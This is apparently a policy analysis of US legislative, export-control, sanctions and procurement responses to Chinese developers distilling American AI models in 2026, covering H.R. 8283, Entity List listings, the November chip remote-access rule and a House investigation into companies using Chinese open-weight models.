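In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, as covering people who access information they are not allowed to reach, but not those who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) concludes that breaking a model's terms is generally not a crime under that law, but that using false accounts to return after a ban might be. An appeals court has upheld convictions of people who entered others' credentials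 to extract protected records from a public website. The bill's first two tests mostly describe this kind of evasion, while the third covers conduct that the Supreme Court left to contract law.

Supporters can point out that the third test covers only terms that specifically forbid training on outputs, and that the bill does not make breaching those terms a crime. But the listing is mandatory, and a small company could lose customers long before the President decided whether to sanction it.

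Maldonado would define an attack as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. This seems the best solution. The main campaigns that Anthropic and the security agencies described involved some disguise, so dropping the third test would barely weaken the bill against the Chinese laboratories. The definition would not cover a foreign company that distilled on a huge scale under its own name, but the American developer could close that company's account.

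### Evidence, cloud companies and research

Maldonado also worries that Commerce would add companies to the public list based on claims by American developers, which compete with them. The bill doesn't require independent verification or provide a way to appeal. Just Security replies that the government already bases sanctions and Entity List decisions on records the public cannot see, so a list and a report to Congress would at least increase openness. The report would, but the bill doesn't require the list to give reasons. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence against each listed company, with classified sources removed. Commerce could do this without exposing customers, for example by giving the dates, the number of exchanges and the reasons for linking the accounts to the company.

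Industry groups have complained about the burden on cloud companies, according to Just Security. The bill imposes no direct duties on these companies, but they would have to screen their customers more carefully if the government added a large Chinese developer to the Entity List. Blocking sanctions would also affect payments, hosting and licences, and might create problems for American firms that had built products on Chinese open-weight models. Officials could limit the disruption by issuing licences and allowing time to wind down existing business, as Just Security suggests, but Huizenga's text does not require them to.

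In *FDD Action's H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (2026)*, an advocacy group that supports the bill argues that it protects legitimate research by separating authorised distillation from theft. But this protection depends on the model's owner, who may not want to authorise research that could embarrass it. A security researcher in London who wanted to measure how easily someone could copy GPT would have to train a copy, and might need OpenAI's permission to avoid becoming an entity of concern. Maldonado wants explicit exemptions for academic research, security testing and open-source development.

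Maldonado is also concerned about the government's own conduct. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which could pressure officials to use training to get around commercial models' refusals. The bill would not penalise the Pentagon, and Maldonado accepts that distilling a lawfully licensed model is different from fraud. But American diplomats may find it harder to complain about broken terms of service if their own government resists such terms.

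Sokhansanj questions the penalties, suggesting that sanctions may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. Sokhansanj would have NIST study how much distillation improves dangerous capabilities before Congress considers stronger measures.

### The amendments IAPS proposed

IAPS published its proposals between the committee vote and Trump's visit to Beijing in May. It called the bill a strong framework but wanted to fill several gaps:

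- **Cooperation.** Commerce would investigate the legal barriers that stop companies from sharing information about misuse.
- **Sharing within government.** Commerce could pass developers' confidential reports to other agencies, such as the Treasury, which would need them to prepare sanctions.
- **Federal use.** Agencies could not use models from entities of concern, except for national security and research.
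- **Trade secrets.** The law would treat every attacker and reseller that Commerce identified as connected to a significant theft of trade secrets.
- **Assessments.** Updates would come at least once a year for five years, instead of once a year for three. The assessment would examine how to prevent and respond to attacks as well as detect them.

The changes to sharing and assessments are sensible and fairly uncontroversial. The ban on federal use would be broader than its rationale supports. IAPS justifies the ban by citing Chinese developers' reliance on distillation, but every developer headquartered in China is an entity of concern, including those that no one has accused of distillation.

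The trade secrets proposal is the most consequential. It would help the President use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the 2022 law on stolen trade secrets. In July, Sokhansanj argued that a model's ordinary answers make poor trade secrets because any customer can obtain them. The case would be different, Sokhansanj accepted, if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but Sokhansanj thought there was no evidence that they had. Anthropic provided some evidence in September, when it reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered reasoning it had tried to hide.

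The September evidence strengthens a trade secrets case against those two companies. It does not justify a definition that would make everyone Commerce identifies a thief, including the French start-up with its 20,000 ordinary answers. Sokhansanj also warned that such a definition could spread into private lawsuits and give developers new rights over what their models write. Congress could avoid most of this risk by limiting the provision to hidden reasoning and other information that developers withhold from customers.

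None of these amendments appears in Huizenga's June text.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. Both the Entity List additions and the sanctions remained optional, so members could support the bill without deciding whether to punish anyone. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* relayed Bloomberg's description of it as Congress's first major step on the issue, with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the possible targets. The full House has not voted on the bill. The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee vote as the bill's last action.

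No senator appears to have introduced a companion bill. The July bill from Schiff and Banks would legally protect developers that cooperate rather than penalize distillers, according to the summary in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

Supporters hoped to pass Huizenga's bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga offered the full text as an amendment on 16 June. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) asked congressional leaders the next day to include it, along with several measures on chips and chipmaking equipment.

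It did not reach the House floor. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists more than 300 amendments to the defence bill, and the only one from Huizenga concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to Office of Speaker Johnson's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported that the Senate version was stalled at the time. There is no public sign that senators had added Huizenga's text to it.

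Negotiators could still have added the bill to the final text after it was left out of the House version, but they seem to have chosen other measures. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in mid-July on a move to include three export-control measures: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. All three deal with chips or the machines that make them. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the same three.

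Huizenga's bill was not among them. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final defence bill, so a late addition was still possible. Otherwise H.R. 8283 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

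## Blacklisting, sanctions and chip limits for Chinese developers

Even without H.R. 8283, existing law lets the President and the Commerce Department restrict a Chinese AI company's purchases, freeze its American property or punish it for stealing trade secrets. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that they had used any of these powers against a company for distillation, although Commerce tightened Chinese developers' access to chips in November.

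### What each measure does

Anyone who wants to send a company on the Entity List goods, software or technology covered by the EAR needs a licence from BIS, which will probably refuse. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests. In Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Joe Khawam calls this a relatively low threshold and argues that the evidence published in February appears to meet it for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

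Listing a company does not freeze its money, stop investors from buying its shares or prevent Americans from using its products. If BIS still holds its longstanding view that using software on a remote server is not an export, Anthropic could also legally let a listed company use Claude. Listing would therefore punish a distiller mainly by making chips harder to get.

A listed company can also buy through subsidiaries. According to Khawam, the risk intelligence company Kharon found that some Chinese technology companies had created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing. BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) announced a remedy that September, a rule automatically extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule for a year under a trade truce with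 China and scheduled its return for 10 November 2026.

IEEPA reaches much further. The President first declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, then sets out in an executive order what conduct can lead to sanctions. Under full blocking sanctions, American banks and companies must freeze any of the target's property they hold, and Americans cannot do business with the target without a Treasury licence. The block automatically covers companies at least half owned by the target. The President can also impose milder measures, such as forbidding American cloud companies to supply computing power for the target's AI training, or blocking individual engineers and account resellers.

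An existing order on cyber-enabled theft might already cover distillation. Khawam would prefer a new one, partly because the existing order allows only blocking.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 applies to foreign people and companies that steal American trade secrets or knowingly benefit from the theft, if the theft is significant and threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. For a company, the President must choose at least five penalties from a list that includes freezing its U.S. assets and adding it to the Entity List, unless he waives them in the national interest.

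It is hard to show that distillers took a trade secret. LawAI, the legal institute that objected to calling distillation "theft", thinks a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed on the facts the developers have described. Fedasiuk disagrees, arguing that the secret is the model's behaviour across millions of conversations rather than any single answer, and that a distiller can extract it only systematically. Sokhansanj's objection applies to most of that behaviour, since any customer can see it, but not to the hidden reasoning that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly recovered. Khawam would not start with the 2022 Act in any case, because its penalties largely duplicate the others and have a less settled legal basis.

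Prosecutors could also charge individuals with computer fraud. But the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, points out that criminal cases against people in China are often unenforceable, even when investigators can identify the suspects.

### American firms with Chinese weights

None of these measures would recall an open-weight model. An American company that has downloaded one can run it on its own computers without sending anything to the developer, so the effect on that company depends on which penalty the government chooses:

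| Measure | Who can impose it now | Effect on an American firm already using the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | BIS, after a committee vote | It can keep running the model but needs a licence to send the developer controlled software or technology |
| IEEPA ban on cloud training | The President, by executive order | None, unless the firm also rents computing power to the developer |
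| IEEPA blocking | The President and the Treasury, under an executive order | It must stop paying or contracting with the developer, and the status of its existing copy is uncertain |
| The 2022 Act | The President, after finding a significant theft | It depends on which penalties he chooses |

Suppose an insurance company in Ohio runs Kimi K3 on its own servers. If BIS listed Moonshot, the insurer could carry on as before. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, the insurer would have to cancel any subscription to Moonshot's own service, but it is less clear whether it could keep using its downloaded copy. The Treasury could treat the licence Moonshot granted for the weights as Moonshot's property. The insurer could reply that the weights are exempt as "informational materials", as Legion LegalTech argued about Fable. No court has settled the question.

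The Treasury could avoid the problem by publishing a general licence for copies that firms downloaded before a certain date. Without one, many companies would probably stop using the model, because their lawyers and customers would not want to be the test case. Khawam expects an Entity List entry to cause American businesses limited disruption, and the later sanctions considerably more.

### The unpublished listing of DeepSeek

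BIS could have blacklisted DeepSeek before OpenAI wrote its February memo. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported on 16 June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved the listing in 2025. The committee, which includes officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, had also approved listing the memory chipmaker CXMT and other companies. But Commerce had not published the entries, and a company is not blacklisted until it does. More than 100 companies were waiting to be listed.

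Reuters did not report why the committee approved listing DeepSeek. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. Either allegation could justify a listing. The committee may also have had OpenAI's first complaints about distillation, but the February memo came too late to influence the vote.

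People familiar with the matter said the delay was deliberate, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. As of June, BIS had not added anyone to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The bureau did not explain the gap, but said it used many tools "on a daily basis". The reported explanation fits well with the timing, since the gap began around the trade truce, and with China's control of most of the rare earth minerals that American carmakers, chipmakers and defence companies need.

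Some of the companies awaiting listing had conduct more alarming than DeepSeek's. Several had allegedly supplied Russian drones that came down in Poland, and others had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Since Commerce was not listing suppliers of military drones either, it seems unlikely that it was holding back because the evidence on distillation was weak.

This also shows a weakness in H.R. 8283, which would require the committee to vote on distillers. The committee had already voted on DeepSeek, and no action followed.

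Chinese commentators welcomed the news. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted the view that the delay, if true, was "a positive signal to help further stabilize bilateral ties". China's Foreign Ministry repeated its objection to the Entity List in general.

### Bessent's threat

The administration's tone changed after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 21 July, the day before Kratsios accused Moonshot by name, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) was among the first reports of the threat.

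China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July by promising to retaliate if Washington punished Chinese companies over distillation, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

Neither government appears to have carried out its threat. By early December there was no sign that the US had added DeepSeek or Moonshot to the Entity List or issued an IEEPA order on distillation, even though the security agencies' September advisory had given officials a much fuller set of allegations to act on.

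Tang (2026), in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding*, reported in June that the Pentagon had put Alibaba on a different list, naming it, BYD and Baidu as Chinese military companies. This designation mostly affects military procurement, and it came before the accusations against Alibaba in the September advisory. BYD is a carmaker, so its inclusion also makes it clear that the Pentagon was not responding to distillation.

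### Zhipu after its listing

Zhipu, or Z.AI, is the best available test of how an Entity List entry affects an AI developer. BIS listed it in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI development.

Zhipu kept releasing models after Washington blacklisted it. Chang reported in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that the company's Hong Kong-listed shares closed 32.8 per cent higher on the day it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The release coincided with the American order that led Anthropic to withdraw its best models, so Washington may have helped Zhipu. Two months later Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

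The listing did not stop Zhipu from distilling either. Anthropic caught the company collecting Claude's answers in June and July 2026, about a year and a half after BIS listed it.

Zhipu has been short of computing power. In January 2026 it cut new sign-ups for its programming service to 20 per cent of their previous level because existing customers were getting poor performance, as *Computing constraints force China’s Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service* reported. But its BIS listing may not be the cause of the shortage. Moonshot, which BIS has not listed, stopped taking new subscriptions in July when demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its computing capacity, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026).

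The two companies had similar problems because most American chip controls apply to all of China. Listing a company has little effect when its suppliers already need a licence they are unlikely to get, but it has more effect when Washington relaxes the general rule. In January 2026, Washington did so by agreeing to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case. Khawam notes that an Entity List entry would override this policy for the listed company. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore had more to lose from a listing in 2026 than Zhipu had a year earlier.

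Nobody can know how good Zhipu's models would have been without the listing, which may have made the company pay more for chips or lose foreign partners. Still, if listing DeepSeek worked no better, it would at most slow the company somewhat. Zhipu's experience is much weaker evidence of what blocking sanctions would do, since they could have cut the company off from American investors and from banks that deal in dollars.

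### Why distillers need chips

Officials often discuss distillation and chip controls together because distillation can partly make up for a lack of chips. A developer with few chips can save computing power by training on a stronger model's worked answers, instead of having its own model find good answers through millions of attempts. CNAS lists distillation alongside chip smuggling and renting foreign computers as ways round China's chip shortage. Khawam cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis which found that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 per cent.

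Training a student model on the collected answers takes little computing power, which weakens Anthropic's argument that chip controls also limit distillation because the student still has to be trained. DeepSeek reported in its V3 technical report that pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million chip-hours. At that rate, one training pass over the 150 to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate for February would take roughly 27,000 to 72,000 chip-hours, or 1 to 3 per cent of the pretraining total. A cluster of 700 similar chips could finish in two to four days.

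A larger model such as Kimi K3 would need more time, and a careful developer would run many experiments before the final pass, but no plausible chip limit would prevent this stage of training. The parts that need the most compute are pretraining the base model, reinforcement learning and serving customers afterwards. Chip controls can weaken or delay a distiller's model by restricting those parts, but they do not keep the model from learning from Claude.

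Alibaba's campaign also suggests that a chip shortage does not fully explain distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that a Malaysian company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba.

### The November rule on remote access

Chinese developers could legally use Nvidia chips that they could not import by renting them in another country. On 19 November 2026, BIS put into effect an interim rule meant to end this, without the usual notice and comment period. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as saying the restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI stands for "super intelligence").

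The rule controls the supply of chips, so BIS did not have to decide whether renting time on them is an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States.

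BIS defines "significant" by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000. The limit is 12 million for all the relevant customers together, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) converts to about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

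A data centre in Malaysia with 5,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 to Moonshot without exceeding the limit, but renting another 100 to Alibaba would exceed it. The operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings that share work over a network, because BIS counts linked data centres as one.

Moonshot could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for pretraining, which requires chips to share results constantly, but it would work for serving customers and for some reinforcement learning. The chips would also be more than enough to fine-tune a model the size of V3 on February's exchanges. The limit seems well suited to slowing the development of new frontier models but almost irrelevant to training on copied answers.

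Morrison Foerster describes several other provisions:

- **Changes of use.** A buyer who acquired chips for a permitted purpose needs a licence before using them to serve Chinese companies above the limit.
- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.
- **Five more countries.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American-owned users.
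- **Model weights.** BIS formally removed the January 2025 control on the weights of closed AI models, which it had not been enforcing.

In the same document that restricted chips, BIS removed the only entry in its regulations written specifically for AI model weights. That removal is slightly at odds with the view that the rule was a response to model theft.

Khawam's proposed ban on cloud training would cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, which the November rule seems to miss. No export takes place when Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would also address this gap, but it has not become law.

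### The Megaspeed listings

A few days after the rule, BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Most of them are connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

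BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say a diversion had happened. BIS does not have to, because the legal standard covers future risk as well as past conduct.

The listings came from an investigation that officials opened in 2024, when they suspected Megaspeed of routing restricted chips to buyers in China. In May 2025, well before the February memo, they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and Nvidia stopped supplying it the following month.

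Neither the rule nor the listings formally punish distillation. BIS did not make the chip limits depend on whether a company had distilled an American model, so a Chinese developer that has never used Claude faces the same limits as Moonshot. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), even Moolenaar, who often accuses China of stealing AI, described the rule only as closing "dangerous export control loopholes." The documents give no evidence that distillation made officials more willing to act against Chinese developers in general, though it may have.

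For example, the US government blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary over chips but took no action against the company's Qwen laboratory, which Anthropic had accused of distilling Claude.

### How far to go

Khawam wants the government to raise the pressure in stages. It would begin by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. If that failed, the President would issue an IEEPA order that stopped American cloud companies from training the laboratories' models, and would block the executives, engineers and resellers involved in particular campaigns. Last, the government would fully block the laboratories and penalize foreign cloud companies that kept serving them. At each stage it would state what the laboratories had to do to get the measures lifted, such as ending their campaigns and dismantling the fraudulent account networks.

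Staging the penalties makes sense because a company that has already suffered the worst one has little reason to stop. But the government would need to verify that a company had stopped, which is difficult when the evidence consists of accounts that resellers disguise. Washington has also undermined the first stage by leaving DeepSeek's approved listing unpublished for months, a delay that Chinese companies could read about in the press.

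Fedasiuk would use many of the same powers but is more careful about when to use them. He would sanction companies that use fake identities and evasion software to extract a competitor's outputs, and leave alone those that distil open models or train on public web pages. He would also have an independent body, such as NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, learn to verify distillation attacks, because the evidence so far comes mainly from the companies that complain about them.

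Fedasiuk and Khawam both emphasise false accounts and deliberate evasion, and neither wants to outlaw distillation as a technique. They differ mostly over whether the existing evidence is good enough to act on. Fedasiuk has the stronger argument. The legal threshold may be low, but a sanction based on a competitor's unpublished records will persuade few foreign governments, and Washington needs their help against resellers. An independent check need not take long if Anthropic and OpenAI hand over their account data.

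Fedasiuk admits that a determined laboratory could still hide behind aggregators and resellers in other countries. He suggests listing those intermediaries too, as Commerce already does with companies that forward restricted goods. This may be the most useful idea in either proposal, because a Singapore reseller with American suppliers and a dollar bank account has more to fear from being listed than a Beijing laboratory that already expects to be refused chips.

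Kessler's reported position rests on the damage Chinese retaliation could do. American AI companies sell very little in China, so Beijing would have to retaliate against someone else, and its strongest weapon is its control over rare earths. Khawam concedes that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. If Washington punished Moonshot on Anthropic's behalf, a carmaker could lose its supply of magnets.

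Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the pause in listings showed trade policy "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. It also seems to have achieved little on distillation. Chinese officials made no concrete commitment when Commerce raised the subject in July, and the campaigns that Anthropic measured that summer were the largest yet.

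The November measures suggest that concern for the trade talks does not rule out all restrictions. BIS was willing to restrict chips throughout Southeast Asia and blacklist an Alibaba subsidiary, though it still targeted companies outside China.

A critic writing in Lawfare objects to both Khawam's and Fedasiuk's proposals, arguing that tighter controls make Chinese companies more dependent on government resources and so give them more reason to pursue the government's priorities, including acquiring foreign technology. This is plausible for companies that need state help to get chips, but less so for Alibaba, which could afford to rent them abroad. The objection also applies more strongly to chip limits, which affect every Chinese developer, than to a sanction that a company could avoid by not committing fraud.

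### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

In late November Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that American measures were beginning to slow two Chinese developers. The Business Times carried the article.

Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. It instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter of the size. One person said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. The company hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

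Moonshot expects the usual gap of about six months between its major models would grow to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computing power. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then appear around mid-2027, and cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing K3. Moonshot needs more of these chips for K4. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that K4 would be significantly larger than K3.

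The rule can hardly explain most of the delay so far, because Z.AI missed a November release and the rule took effect only on 19 November, with existing data centres given until February to comply. Anthropic's new defences are a more likely cause, since it introduced them between late August and October, when Z.AI would have been training the model. Z.AI could also have missed the date because a model four times as large as its predecessor is hard to train and software projects are often late.

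The effects of chip limits and distillation safeguards will be harder to tell apart from now on. Data centres in Asia have started approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to a headline in The Business Times, so some Chinese developers may lose computing power before the February deadline. They will be losing access to Claude's reasoning at the same time. Each loss makes the other worse, because developers who can't copy good answers need more chips to find them through reinforcement learning, and copied answers are more useful when chips are scarce. If GLM-5.5 appears in March with disappointing scores, it will be impossible to say how much each loss contributed.

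Z.AI could separate the effects by using its own records to compare how long its computers sat idle waiting for data with how long its engineers waited for computers, but it has little reason to publish those records. Its staff may also find it convenient to blame US restrictions for a late model, and American officials will readily agree.

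## Limits on using Chinese models in the United States

Chip limits and better safeguards may slow the next Chinese models, but they don't affect the ones American companies have already downloaded. Some officials and members of Congress want to restrict the use of those models in the United States. The restrictions would fall on American users of the finished models, who usually had no part in extracting anything from Claude or ChatGPT. The government could enforce them without catching distillers or tracing resellers, but it would have to know where a model came from, which can be hard to determine.

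The narrowest limit is a ban on using Chinese models on government devices, which stops an official from opening DeepSeek's app on a work phone. A procurement ban also stops agencies from buying products that contain a Chinese model, and contractors from using one for government work. A disclosure rule would let private companies use Chinese models if they told their customers. A general ban would forbid private use too. Federal law so far contains only bans on government use, and the binding ones apply to DeepSeek and its affiliates.

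### The government bans on DeepSeek

In April 2025, the Select Committee asked Congress to ban federal procurement of Chinese AI models and keep them off government devices, ANI reported. Congress passed a narrower restriction that December in the annual defence law. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of DeepSeek's AI from the Pentagon's systems and devices. It also covers AI from High-Flyer, from anyone High-Flyer funds or supports, and from companies in which it holds at least 20 per cent.

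Contractors may not use this AI to perform a Pentagon contract, but they can still use it for other customers. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, security testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical work. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a companion provision, section 6604, which requires the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

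The law is much weaker on other Chinese developers. The Secretary need only "consider" issuing guidance to remove their models, and contractors have to remove them only if he issues it. Summaries tend to omit this distinction. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, treats any AI from a China-based company as "Covered AI", but the statute reserves that term for DeepSeek and High-Flyer. A contractor who wrote Pentagon software with a tool built on Moonshot's Kimi would not break section 1532 unless the Secretary had issued guidance that covered Moonshot.

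Freshfields identifies a difficulty in the ban on "successor" models. If an American company fine-tunes a DeepSeek model and renames it, the result is presumably still DeepSeek's AI, but it is much less clear how to classify an American model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers. The Pentagon may well have to decide this question, because Nvidia distilled its Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight ones.

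A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would cover every federal agency. On 25 June 2025, Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, announced it with members of the Select Committee. The House version was introduced the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement regulation in No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142)*. Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) explains that a federal council on purchasing risks would publish a list of AI developed by foreign adversaries, currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not use anything on it. Agencies seeking an exception would have to notify Congress and the White House budget office in writing, according to LegisTrack's bill summary. Congress does not appear to have passed either version, and two House chairmen were still recommending a similar ban in November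 2026.

All of these measures predate the February memo. OpenAI's earlier complaint may have contributed to them, but their supporters also objected that DeepSeek stored Americans' data in China and had links to the Communist Party.

### The joint investigation

On 29 April 2026, House committee chairmen Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who leads the Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They sent letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that the chairmen wanted to know which models the companies used, why they had chosen them, and what they had said to the Chinese developers.

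When the House Homeland Security Committee announced the joint investigation in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), it cited growing concern that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities without authorisation. But according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), the chairmen's "prime cause for concern" about Airbnb was a remark by its chief executive, Brian Chesky. He had said in October 2025, four months before the February memo, that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen.

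The chairmen added DoorDash, the food delivery company, on 31 July. All three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted frontier AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. The developers had useful firsthand knowledge of distillation, but some would also gain customers if American companies stopped using Chinese models.

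The committees published their findings on 20 November in a report of about 50 pages with a classified annex. They called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law, but its author had read only roughly the first 20 pages.

According to the companies' own evidence, Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Spending figures are therefore a poor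 measure of how widely American companies use the models.

The committees reached five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. They choose the models for their price, their near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms are helping to supply Chinese developers' training data.
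4. Beijing deliberately uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on China, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for them.
5. The risks are increasing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

For the first finding, the committees cited Chinese models' 41 per cent share of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. The companies' accounts are better evidence, because people around the world use the repository and a download may be only an experiment. The second finding is hard to dispute, since the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

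The fourth finding depends partly on Chinese sources. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But companies have their own reasons to release weights. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.AI, said in an interview quoted by Lawfare that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". This is a fairly ordinary way for an unfamiliar supplier to win customers, and Beijing could also encourage it for strategic reasons.

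China may stop releasing its best models openly. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Airbnb could keep running its current copy of Qwen but might not be able to get the next version.

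### The Huawei comparison

In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, the chairmen compared Chinese AI models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen argued that AI would be worse, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

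It can be hard to trace the use of Chinese models in American products. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the base model.

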